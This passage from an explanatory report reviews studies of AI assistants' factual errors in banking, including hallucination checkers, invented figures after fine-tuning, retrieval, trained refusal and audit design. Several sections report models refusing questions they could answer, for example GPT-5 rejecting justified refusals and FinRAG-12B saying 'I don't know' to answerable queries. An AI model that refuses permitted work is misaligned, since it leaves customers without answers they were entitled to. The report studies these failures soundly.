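About two-thirds of the training answers contained errors, far more than a working assistant should produce. If the share in the test was about 65%, a checker that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 79 on the last row of the table. At that share, Phi-4-mini's precision and recall would mean that it wrongly flagged about 23% of correct answers. If 60 of 1,000 replies to customers were wrong, it would catch about 53 of them and wrongly flag about 220 correct replies. Phi-4 would catch 58 and wrongly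 flag about 29.

### Conversations about Korean finance

A customer's question often depends on what came before, as in "And can I do that online?" In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested checkers on whole conversations. GPT-4o wrote both sides of Korean dialogues between a customer and an assistant, each with four to eight questions, based on documents from South Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors into the replies, usually by changing a few words, and people reviewed every test item. The finished test has 404 correct and 404 wrong replies.

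The errors are of five types:

- **Contradiction.** The reply confuses two financial terms (such as a credit loan and a mortgage loan), changes a number, drops or reverses a qualifier like "minimum", or conflicts with an earlier reply.
- **Unsupported addition.** The reply contains an invented detail or an opinion.
- **Irrelevance.** The reply answers a different question, for example by giving a period when the customer asked about a method.
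- **Answer without evidence.** Cho and colleagues kept the original reply but replaced the passages with similar ones that lack the answer.
- **Unjustified refusal.** They kept the passages but replaced the reply with a refusal.

Models acting as checkers scored as follows, without any extra training:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Wrong replies caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 84% | 88% |
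| GPT-5 | 83% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72% | 53% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 96% | 52% |

Llama caught nearly every wrong reply only because it flagged almost every reply, including about 88% of the correct ones. Qwen3 8B missed almost half of the wrong replies.

Cho and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 2,624 examples, each with a short rationale covering first whether the passages contain the answer and then whether the reply fits them. On a harder task with separate labels for justified and unjustified refusals, the model's accuracy rose from 69% to 90%, above GPT-5's 86%. The same training without the rationales reached only 82%. The fine-tuned model recognised 86% of the wrong answers and accepted 97% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 60 of 1,000 replies were wrong, it would catch about 52 of them and raise about 26 false alarms, far fewer than estimated for Phi-4-mini.

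Refusals remained difficult to check. GPT-5 recognised 90% of unjustified refusals but accepted only 35% of justified ones, so a bank that used it as a checker would often block correct replies that the bank's terms don't cover a customer's question. Models also struggled to catch answers that confused financial terms. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, caught more wrong numbers than the 8-billion version but hardly any more of these confusions.

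### Checking the reasons behind a decision

The same kind of check can compare a model's reasons with the facts it was given. American Express researchers tried this in *Empowering Small Language Models with Factual Hallucination-Aware Reasoning for Financial Classification* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the company's practices.

Three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters classified applicants in a public German dataset as good or bad credit risks and gave reasons. Yuan and colleagues marked the reasons that conflicted with the applicant's details and trained three small text classifiers to recognise such conflicts. The software then sent the model a list of its wrong reasons and prompted it for a new decision.

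With the best classifier, the F1 score of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 76.4 to 80.7, as high as with feedback from human experts. Gemma 2 2B rose from 67.1 to 69.4, and Phi-3.5 stayed at 67.1. The test had only 100 cases, half of them good risks. Working back from the published scores, Llama's wrong decisions fell from 29 to 23. At best, feedback corrected six decisions and made none worse, and chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 3% of the time. If feedback corrected seven decisions and made one worse, the figure would be 7%.

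A score of 67.1 is also barely better than a model would get by approving every applicant. Gemma and Phi each approved 99 of the 100 applicants before any feedback, and Phi still approved 99 afterwards.

The feedback has to point to specific reasons. When Llama judged its own reasons one at a time, its score didn't change, but when it reviewed them all together, its score fell to 27.3. A bank that asks a small model to "check your answer" could therefore make the answer worse. Factual errors in the reasons correlated only weakly with wrong decisions (0.04 to 0.20), so correct reasons don't guarantee a correct decision.

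### Setting uncertainty against the evidence

A checker can also measure how much the supplied text changes the probability of an answer. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, does this with a method called ECLIPSE. Its central quantity is

evidence lift = ln p(answer | question, text) − ln p(answer | question)

Suppose the model gives "2.5%" a probability of 0.05 from the Easy Saver question alone and 0.90 when the prompt also includes the terms. The lift is ln 18, or 2.9. If the probability of "3.5%" falls from 0.05 to 0.01, its lift is −1.6. A lift near zero suggests that the model is not using the text. ECLIPSE uses a logistic regression to combine lift with the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers and several other token-probability measures. It requires 12 model calls per answer.

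Singha tested it with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls. Each question had a correct answer and an altered one that contained a wrong number, a swapped name, a reversed direction or an invented fact. The AUROC over these 200 answers was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy alone.

The paper's title also claims a 92% cut in the hallucination rate. That figure applies when each method shows only the 30% of answers it rates most reliable. Two of the 60 answers selected by ECLIPSE were wrong (3.3%), compared with 26 of the 60 selected by entropy alone (43.3%). The 95% interval for ECLIPSE's error rate runs from about 1% to 11%.

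Entropy alone was bound to do badly in this test because it depends on the question and the text, not on the answer under review. The correct and altered answers to a question should therefore get about the same value, so the 92% improvement is over something close to random choice. At 90% coverage, ECLIPSE showed only 13% fewer wrong answers than entropy alone, 80 of 180 compared with 92. No method could have done better at that coverage, because 100 of the 200 answers were wrong and withholding 20 can remove at most 20 errors. A test in which half the answers are wrong can't predict the reduction for an assistant that is wrong 6% of the time.

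Singha also acknowledges a problem with the test, because one of the measures directly penalises facts that contradict the evidence, and many of the wrong answers were created by adding such contradictions. The method also needs real token probabilities. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't provide them, so Singha used rough estimates, and the AUROC fell to 0.59. A bank that runs its own small model has these probabilities and could calculate the lift with little computation, but Singha didn't test any model known to be small.

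### Inserted errors and real ones

Deliberately inserted errors can leave traces that real errors don't. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers in PHANTOM, a benchmark about company filings. The wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0, so a checker could do well just by counting words.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also had a model insert errors of nine kinds and measured how many an AI judge missed. The judge missed 7% of wrong numbers but 38% of reasoning errors, and within most kinds it was more likely to miss an answer the more that answer differed from the correct one. A revised prompt that had the judge compare each answer with the correct one raised its accuracy from 80% to 96%, but a bank doesn't have the correct answer when it checks a live reply.

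How well a check detects errors can depend on how researchers made them. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a similarity check easily caught wrong answers made by swapping answers between questions, but it could catch plausible errors written by ChatGPT only by flagging every correct answer too. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) found a similar gap in image captions, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 at locating inserted errors and 0.10 at locating real ones.

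Training on inserted errors can still help a checker find real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on inserted errors in reviews of scientific papers found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. It also flagged 22% of the reviews without errors, so only about one flag in 14 was correct.

For finance, the best evidence on real errors comes from a deployed Korean chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 replies for problems of any kind. Experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 hallucinations, from which Cho and colleagues estimate that about 22% of all replies contained one. The mix of errors was very different from the one in their test:

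| Kind of error | Inserted in the test | Found in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 39% | 20% |
| Unsupported addition | 19% | 37% |
| Irrelevance | 19% | 9% |
| Answer without evidence | 10% | 29% |
| Unjustified refusal | 13% | 5% |

If the catch rate for each kind of error is weighted by how often the chatbot makes that kind, GPT-5's overall rate falls only slightly, from about 78% to 76%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as inserted ones of the same kind, but Cho and colleagues didn't run the checkers on the chatbot's replies.

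### Outdated terms and missing conditions

A reply can match the supplied text and still be false, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*. Conversely, a correct reply can fail the check if the text is outdated. If a bank's collection still contains a leaflet giving the UK deposit protection limit as £85,000, the figure before December 2025, and the assistant correctly gives it as £120,000, the checker will label the claim contradicted and may replace it with the old figure. Assessors flagged outdated reference documents as one of the Korean chatbot's problems. ECLIPSE has the same weakness, because an outdated leaflet can raise the probability of an outdated answer.

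When two filings conflict, Guo and colleagues' system uses the most recent one and flags the conflict. Restated figures still caused 31% of its false alarms. For a bank, the newest text isn't always the right one, since a new rate may apply only to accounts opened after a certain date. Each passage therefore needs a record of the dates and accounts it covers, and the search has to use that record.

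A reply can also mislead when the trusted text supports every sentence in it. The Easy Saver reply says the customer can withdraw money at any time without a charge, and the terms support this. Suppose the next line of the terms reads: "In any month in which you make a withdrawal, we pay interest at 0.5%." A customer with about £12,000 in the account would lose roughly £20 in interest for each month with a withdrawal, so someone who withdrew a small sum every month would earn about £60 a year instead of £300.

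Claim-by-claim checking misses this omission, so the bank would also need a checklist of required points, like the one graders use. Staff would have to choose which conditions to list, because a reply that repeated every condition would be as long as the terms themselves.

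## Reducing errors through training, retrieval and refusal

Besides checking finished replies, which doesn't make future errors less likely, a bank can change how the model produces its answers. It can fine-tune the model on financial text, supply the relevant terms with each question, train the model to say "I don't know", or leave calculations and current rates to ordinary software. Fine-tuning can add errors as well as remove them.

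### Invented amounts after financial training

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, September 2026) measured how financial training affects the amounts of money in a model's summaries. Li and Liu fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They trained the language version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and risk lists in the style of company reports, and the numeracy version on the same kind of material plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

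All three models summarised the same 240 short texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from US companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no amounts of money. A program flagged any summary with a currency amount that it couldn't match to the source text. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Texts | Base model | Language version | Numeracy version |
|---|---|---|---|
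| All 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 120 without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 120 with amounts | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |
| 160 synthetic | 0% | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| 80 from annual reports | 18.8% | 90.0% | 77.5% |

The base model's true rate of invented amounts is probably close to zero. Two people independently marked a sample of summaries, and the program wrongly flagged seven that both considered clean. In six of the seven, the base model had copied real amounts correctly. The program missed only about 1% of the summaries with invented amounts, so marking errors do not explain the large increase after fine-tuning.

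The paper's abstract gives 98% for the numeracy version, but the results section gives 90.8%, which matches the underlying count of 218 out of 240. An appendix compares the results with "original findings" from a smaller set of synthetic texts, so the 98% may be left over from an earlier draft.

Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. One text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%, but the language version gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. Of the language version's summaries, 97% mentioned operating cash flow in dollars and 37% included "USD 3.3 billion". The numeracy version repeated different figures, including "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries.

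Li and Liu call this template injection. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and to have memorised a few values to fill the gaps, though Li and Liu did not trace the values to particular training examples. A bank could create the same problem by training an assistant on past replies that often mention a £25 fee. The assistant might then quote £25 to customers whose accounts have no fee.

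Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the inventions. Another version, trained only on calculations, got 32% of 50 test calculations right to within 1%, while the base model got none. But the calculation examples always required a number, so they didn't train the model to leave one out.

It is less clear that the numeracy training made the problem worse. The numeracy version had 3,500 training examples and the language version only 1,000, so Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 language examples. The control invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26 points below the numeracy version, and they attribute the gap to the calculations and concept questions. However, the control often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu accept that this lowered the 64.6% but say it doesn't affect the 26-point gap, although a lower figure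 for the control necessarily widens the gap. The numeracy version also did worse than the language version only on synthetic texts. On real annual reports, it had 62 flagged summaries out of 80, compared with 72 for the language version.

The study examined summaries, rather than answers to customers, from one older model trained on a small, repetitive dataset. It shows that financial fine-tuning can do serious damage, but not how often that happens.

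### A personal-finance model with better reviews

*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for personal finance. The training data started from about 19,000 Reddit questions about debt, retirement, tax, budgeting and similar subjects. AI models wrote the answers using passages from sources such as Investopedia, and other AI models chose the best draft at each stage.

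Two AI judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, then ranked eight models' answers to 504 new questions. The fine-tuned model came fourth on relevance, behind models with 12, 27 and 32 billion parameters. It ranked above a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on plausibility but below it on accuracy. The judges' instructions defined a plausible answer as one that sounds reasonable to a typical user, whether or not it is correct. A model that ranks higher for plausibility than for accuracy is a poor choice for a bank worried about confident errors.

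In one published example, the model gave a wrong answer in a confident tone. Someone in their early fifties asked about moving a US retirement account into a Roth IRA, which means paying tax on the money now in exchange for tax-free withdrawals later. The model recommended moving everything at once and reporting the move as a "non-deductible contribution", which is a different transaction on the tax form. Theerthala also found outdated tax brackets and grant programmes that don't exist. Such errors were most common on tax and insurance.

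This study and Li and Liu's don't contradict each other, because they differ in both data and grading. Theerthala's training questions were varied and the answers drew on retrieved text, which probably makes a model less likely to memorise a few stock figures than 1,000 examples in a narrow format would. Li and Liu checked amounts against a source before and after training, whereas Theerthala's judges only ranked eight models against each other. A ranking gives no error rate, and the original Qwen3-8B wasn't one of the eight. Theerthala's results therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made Qwen more or less accurate, and an increase in invented figures could have gone unnoticed.

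In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on about 2 million examples, just over half of them financial. They work for Dragon LLM, which makes the finance-trained models. After training, Llama 3.1 8B could expand 48% of English financial acronyms, up from 38%, and Qwen3 8B could expand 49%, up from 39%. The training improved the models' vocabulary, but both still got about half of the acronyms wrong.

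The effect on answers drawn from supplied documents was mixed. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of incorrect claims fell from 21% to 18%, but the share of claims that the documents supported also fell, from 87% to 82%. An AI judge measured both shares, and it made some obvious mistakes. In one case, a document listed two cash-flow figures, $5,641 and $9,108, without saying which year each belonged to. The judge gave a support score of 0.20 to an answer with the first figure and 1.00 to an answer with the second, although both figures came from the document. Such mistakes make changes of three to five points hard to trust.

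Training on preferred answers has the same measurement problem. Lyngkhoi and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the better of two replies to each of 2,000 wealth-management questions, then trained their 4-billion-parameter assistant to favour the chosen replies. The similarity of its answers to the reference texts barely changed, from 0.9134 to 0.9142, and they did not measure factual errors.

A bank that fine-tunes a model for tone or vocabulary should therefore grade the model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It should also look for amounts that recur in unrelated answers. Li and Liu suggest treating any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs, whatever the input, as a sign of template injection.

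### How retrieval supplies the facts

Fine-tuning stores facts in the model's parameters, where they go out of date. Retrieval keeps them in documents that the bank can replace. Suppose a customer asks, "What will it cost me to pay off my fixed-rate mortgage early?" A typical system works as follows:

1. Before any customer asks, software splits the bank's documents into passages of a few hundred words and records which products and dates each one covers.
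2. It computes an embedding for every passage.
3. When the question arrives, it computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages with the most similar ones.
4. A second model compares the question with each fetched passage and keeps the best few.
5. The software puts those passages into the prompt, numbered, and instructs the assistant to answer only from them and to cite the numbers.

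Theerthala's data-generation system fetched 25 passages from each of two collections and kept 15 in all. Katerenchuk and colleagues gave their banking model, FinRAG-12B, five passages per test question, of which only one or two were relevant. Because models tend to overlook text in the middle of a long prompt, the researchers put the relevant passage in a different position each time during training.

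Each step can fail. The search may return the charge for personal loans instead of mortgages, or miss the right passage because the bank calls it a "redemption fee". Suppose the search finds the needed passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. For the other 10%, the model refuses a share r of the questions and gets the rest wrong. The share of all questions with a wrong answer is

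wrong answers = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × (1 − r)

If the model never refuses, 14.5% of its answers are wrong, and more than two-thirds of those errors occur when the passage containing the answer is missing. If the model refuses 80% of the time when that passage is missing, the error rate drops to 6.5%. Retrieval therefore reduces errors much more when the model can tell that the passages don't contain the answer.

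Models often can't tell whether the text they are given is enough to answer a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when it wasn't. Smaller models, including Gemma 2, often hallucinated or refused even when the text contained the answer. These models are now old, but it is still useful to test for the two failures separately.

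### Training a banking model to say "I don't know"

Katerenchuk and colleagues built FinRAG-12B by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B to answer from retrieved passages and to refuse when the passages don't contain the answer. They made 17,795 refusal examples from real banking conversations. Each example pairs a customer's question with on-topic passages that lack the answer, and the correct reply is "I don't know".

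The share of such examples matters, because too few leave the model inventing answers and too many make it refuse questions it could answer. Katerenchuk and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. They chose 22% and report that the model refused far too often above 26%, but they don't give scores for each share.

The 22% figure doesn't match the paper's table of training data, which lists 17,795 refusals among 98,648 examples, or 18%. The paper seems to have divided by the 80,853 other examples instead of the total. A bank that took the 22% literally would add about 5,000 more refusals to the same data.

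The order of training had a much larger effect. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained the model first on 60,354 examples of answering from documents, then on 38,294 examples that included all the refusals. A trial version trained in these two stages refused 13.2% of test questions, compared with 46.5% when they mixed all the data together.

The test had 258 questions from three financial institutions, some of them unanswerable from the passages supplied.

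| | Gemma 3 12B, before training | FinRAG-12B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" replies | 4.3% | 12.0% | 20.2% |
| Answer quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.70 | 6.21 | 5.72 |
| Citation quality, from 0 to 100 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| QA F1 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.900 |

Training improved answer quality but lowered citation quality by 7 points, both as scored by AI judges. It also lowered QA F1 by 0.028. QA F1 combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions that get an answer. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute the original model's higher citation score to its citing many passages, whether or not they are relevant.

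The QA F1 is lower partly because it covers only answerable questions and so does not penalize a model for inventing answers to the others. A trial version trained without refusal examples had the highest QA F1, 0.972, but it refused only one of the 258 questions, and that refusal was wrong.

Other results from Katerenchuk and colleagues cast doubt on their description of GPT-4.1 as refusing too often and FinRAG-12B as well balanced. The version trained on mixed data refused about 120 questions, and 39% of those refusals were correct, so at least 47 of the 258 questions, or 18%, must have been unanswerable. FinRAG-12B refused only 31, so even if all those refusals were correct, it answered at least 16 questions that it should have refused. The original Gemma model answered at least 36 such questions. GPT-4.1 refused 52, which is much closer to the minimum of 47, although its lower QA F1 suggests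 that some of those refusals were wrong.

Models can also refuse answerable questions. In the two-stage trial version, which is close to the final model, only 56% of the refusals were correct (about 19 of 34). About 15 customers with an answerable question would have got "I don't know", while at least 28 unanswerable questions would have got an answer.

Results from live use are better, but they don't measure errors. At a large US credit union, the share of queries resolved without staff rose from 77.4% with an older model to 84.5% with FinRAG-12B. Some of these resolved queries may be confident errors, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may not ask for a person. The lead researcher's employer, Backbase, sells the system, and nobody outside the company can rerun the test because the questions are private.

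### When trained refusal fails

FinRAG-12B learned to refuse when the passages lack the answer. Developers can also train a model to refuse questions it can't answer from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the usual method, R-tuning, in which the developer finds questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer per question, whereas abstention based on disagreement among samples requires several.

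Refusal training doesn't always carry over to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on real knowledge of the subject from those that don't. After training on 1,000 errors that didn't draw on such knowledge, a LLaMA model refused 82% of new questions that had produced errors of the same kind. Training on errors that did draw on real knowledge generalised poorly, because those errors have no common pattern in the model's activations. Giving the old £85,000 limit for UK deposit protection is probably an error of this kind, since the answer draws on some real knowledge of the subject.

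Refusal can also depend on a single line of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts lacked that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. FinRAG-12B's prompt contains such an instruction in both training and use. A developer who shortens the prompt to save computing could remove the refusals without noticing, unless the bank repeats its unanswerable test questions after every change.

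### Leaving arithmetic to a calculator

For calculations, the model can write a short program, or choose a ready-made function, and let software compute the answer. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) tested how much this helps small models on 500 word problems, which had six-digit numbers and two to six steps of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The models had one worked example and no extra training, and ran with their reasoning mode off. The programs were in Lean, a language better known for checking proofs.

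| Model | Correct when working in words | Correct when writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11% | 26% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 94% |

Python works just as well as Lean. In a separate comparison, Liu and Ran fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,353 school-level problems for each method. On the same 500 test problems, the model then got 38.4% right when working in words, 95.0% with Python and 94.6% with Lean.

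The smallest model benefits less because it often writes the wrong program. After fine-tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy with Lean was 86.5% on two-step problems but 44.0% on four-step ones, although at least 96% of its programs ran in both cases. Most of its errors therefore came from programs that ran but calculated the wrong thing, so the bank would see no error message.

The gain from writing programs is also smaller when the arithmetic is easy. On a set of simpler word problems, writing programs raised fine-tuned Qwen3 8B's score only from 84% to 88%, and on another set of mathematics questions its score fell from 86% to 81%. Six-digit multiplication is harder than the arithmetic most customers need, though compound interest over 25 years is also hard to work out in words. None of these tests used financial formulas.

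Writing programs helped less on credit-card questions, where Hiray and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by at most 6.2 points. The gain for Qwen3 8B on six-digit problems was more than 50 points. Liu and Ran's questions spell out each operation, whereas a card agreement requires the model to work out which rule applies. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) says that using a tool "relocates" the need to reason rather than removing it.

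For the earlier £10,000 loan at a flat 5%, a model that chose the function for reducing-balance loans would give a monthly payment of £299.71 instead of £319.44. Giving the wrong figure to the penny may make it more convincing. A bank can reduce this risk by storing the rate type with each product, so that the software chooses the formula and the model only identifies the product. For a loan from another lender, the assistant would have to ask the customer which type of rate applies.

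### Looking up current rates and limits

A database is a better source for today's savings rate than a search through documents, because it can hold one current value per account, while several leaflets may give different rates for the same account. The model identifies which account the customer means and writes "The Easy Saver pays [current rate]", and the software fills in the figure. The model doesn't generate the digits, so it can't write 3.5% when the stored rate is 2.5%.

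Tax allowances and legal limits also need dates and countries. For example, the table would keep both the old and new UK deposit protection limits, each with the dates when it applies. Theerthala recommends tables like this, along with calculators, as the most useful additions to the personal-finance model, but did not test them.

The lookup can still return the wrong row if the customer holds an older version of the Easy Saver with a lower rate, or lives in a country the question doesn't mention. If the customer has logged in, the software can take the account type from the bank's records instead of relying on the model. For general questions, the assistant has to ask for these details or state its assumption. No study cited here measures how often small models choose the wrong account or country in such a lookup.

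### What each measure leaves uncorrected

| Measure | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial fine-tuning | Unfamiliar terms and acronyms | Outdated rules; it can add memorised figures |
| Retrieval | Expired or foreign rules, rarely stated fees, terms that the bank defines in its own way | Answers based on a wrong, old or missing passage |
| Trained refusal | Invented answers when the passages lack the fact | Errors based on partial knowledge; it adds refusals of answerable questions |
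| Calculator | Wrong arithmetic and early rounding | Wrong formulas and wrong inputs |
| Database of rates and limits | Outdated or miscopied figures | The wrong account, date or country, and wrong explanations of a correct figure |

Reversed causes and false premises are the hardest errors to correct with any of these methods. For example, a customer may ask when their five-year fixed rate will come down after a Bank of England cut. Even if the database supplies the correct rate and the calculator the correct payment, the assistant can still wrongly promise a lower payment next month. Retrieval may make this more likely if the question's wording leads the search to passages about tracker mortgages.

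Refusal training helps only partly with such questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested models on datasets that include 4,730 questions, some with sound premises and some with false ones. A method that fits the training answers to what the model already knows had the best F1 score for refusing the right questions, but the results suggest that refusing more unanswerable questions also means refusing more answerable ones.

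The bank can instead write the correction into its documents. The search could then retrieve a passage such as "Your fixed rate stays the same until the fixed period ends, even if Bank Rate changes", and the model could cite it. Staff could write similar passages for other common misunderstandings, such as the belief that a bond fund gains value when interest rates rise. They would have to collect these misunderstandings from customers' questions, because a product's terms usually don't mention them.

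## Auditing a deployed assistant and answering for its errors

Training, retrieval and refusal can each remove some errors and add others, so a bank can't work out its assistant's error rate from published results for the same model. It has to test the assistant its customers use, and keep testing it after launch. The results also matter legally, because the bank is usually responsible for a wrong explanation its assistant gives.

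### Recording the set-up and choosing questions

Auditors first record the exact model version, prompt, compression, temperature and retrieval settings that customers get, and save a copy of the document collection. Testers who change any of these are testing a different assistant. For example, compressing a model to 4 bits can make it lose facts, and removing one line from a prompt can stop the model from refusing unanswerable questions. Without this record, nobody can tell later which version the results describe, which is a problem with Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's model.

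The testers then group questions by product, because one average can hide a weak subject. Suppose 70% of customers' questions are about savings, 25% about loans and 5% about pensions, and the assistant gets 2%, 8% and 30% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.9%

Pension questions make up a twentieth of all questions but almost a third of the errors. A test with equal numbers of questions from each group would give an error rate of 13.3%, so the testers should report each group separately and weight the overall rate by how often customers ask each kind of question.

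The answer key also needs a country and a date for every question, because the correct deposit protection limit depends on both. Some questions should leave out the country, as customers do, to test whether the assistant asks for it or assumes one.

A test made up only of clear, answerable questions would miss several kinds of failure. The testers should add questions with false premises, such as one from a customer who believes a fixed rate will fall, and questions that the bank's documents don't answer. They should pair each of these with an answerable question on the same subject, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would pass. They should also ask the same questions in different words, because the assistant may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly.

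### Rewordings

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how much prompt wording matters for ten small models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. They kept the questions the same and changed the prompt around them, for example by paraphrasing, moving or omitting the instruction, or by adding three worked examples. Each model answered 500 questions per test with each prompt.

The table shows results for the five models studied most closely. The middle columns give accuracy at sorting short news items by topic, first with the instruction next to the request for an answer, then with the news item between them. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst of four prompts on school science questions.

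| Model | News, instruction next to the request | News, instruction moved | Science, best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 28% | 10 points |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 82% | 47% | 5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% | 34% | 37 points |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 42% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 66% | 5 points |

Moving the instruction made much less difference on science questions, at most about 6 points, so most of Gemma's 37-point gap must come from the other changes. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to wording. Across the ten models, the correlation between size and sensitivity ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 on the five tests, and none was statistically significant.

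The tests used multiple-choice and sorting tasks, and none focused on personal finance or graded written explanations. They varied the developer's wording, not the customer's. The results are a strong reason to fix the prompt before testing, but only indirect evidence of what happens when one customer writes "early repayment charge" and another writes "fee for paying it off".

A bank could test whether errors depend on wording by writing four versions of each question. If the assistant gets 6% of the answers wrong, the share of questions with at least one wrong answer could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. At 6%, the assistant gets the same questions wrong in every wording, which suggests that it lacks the fact or has the wrong rule. At 24%, it gets each affected question wrong in only one wording, and the bank might fix the problem by adding customers' own terms to its documents. The four versions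 still count as one question when the bank calculates a margin of error.

The testers should keep the full text of every reply so that they can mark it again if the first marking was faulty. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering, average accuracy on science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Their marking program had looked for the answer only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A program that searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" measured accuracy at 76%.

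### Severity and limits for release

Unlike a wrong statement date, a wrong withdrawal deadline can leave a customer with an expensive loan, so graders should record how much each error could cost and whether the customer could undo the damage. An AI judge can grade the answers first, with experts checking every answer it flags for a serious error and a random sample of the rest. *Can AI move the dial for the consumers of financial services*, a summary of the FCA's pilots by the law firm Burges Salmon, also concludes that testing needs both human and automated evaluation.

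The bank should set a limit for each grade before it sees the results, because it is tempting to choose a limit that the assistant has just met. Ryt Bank also grades its limits, with a stricter one for hallucinations in payments and transfers than for harmless ones. A limit also determines the size of the test. If no errors of a given grade appear, the number of questions needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit is

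n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − limit), rounded up

| Grade | Constructed error | Limit | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The wrong date for a monthly statement | 5% | 59 |
| Costly but reversible | A savings rate of 3.5% instead of 2.5% | 2% | 149 |
| Severe | "It's too late to withdraw from your loan", on day five of 14 | 0.5% | 598 |

If one severe error appears, the bank needs about 950 questions to support the same 0.5% limit. Many banks won't be able to afford enough expert marking to show that severe errors are rare. They could narrow the assistant's job instead, for example by sending all questions about withdrawal rights to staff.

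### Repeating the test

The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, prompt, documents or search settings. Asking the same questions before and after a change gives the most precise comparison. But developers gradually tune an assistant to questions they have seen, so each round also needs new ones.

An assistant can become less accurate even if nobody updates it. For example, one that gives the UK deposit protection limit as £85,000 has been wrong since the limit changed on 1 December 2025. The bank therefore needs a calendar of changes to tax, rates and legal limits, and should retest the assistant on the affected questions on each date.

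Test questions also differ from what customers ask. For example, unsupported additions made up about twice as large a share of the errors in the deployed Korean finance chatbot as in the researchers' test. The bank could find such differences by reading a random sample of live conversations. This is harder for the developer of a phone app that runs the model locally, because the conversations may never leave the phone. The developer can ask users to share them, but the users who agree may not be typical.

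### A detector in daily use

A bank with thousands of conversations a day can't have staff read them all, so it might use a detector, such as a probe or a claim checker, to choose which ones they read. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, 600 of them wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 1,420 answers, of which 480 are wrong and 940 are right, and misses 120 wrong answers.

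Only 34% of the flags are useful. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers the detector catches and c the share of right answers it clears, then

useful share of flags = e · s / (e · s + (1 − e) · (1 − c))

The useful share falls quickly as errors become rarer, even though the detector works just as well:

| Wrong answers in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Useful share of flags |
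|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 900 | 47% |
| 600 | 480 | 120 | 940 | 34% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7% |

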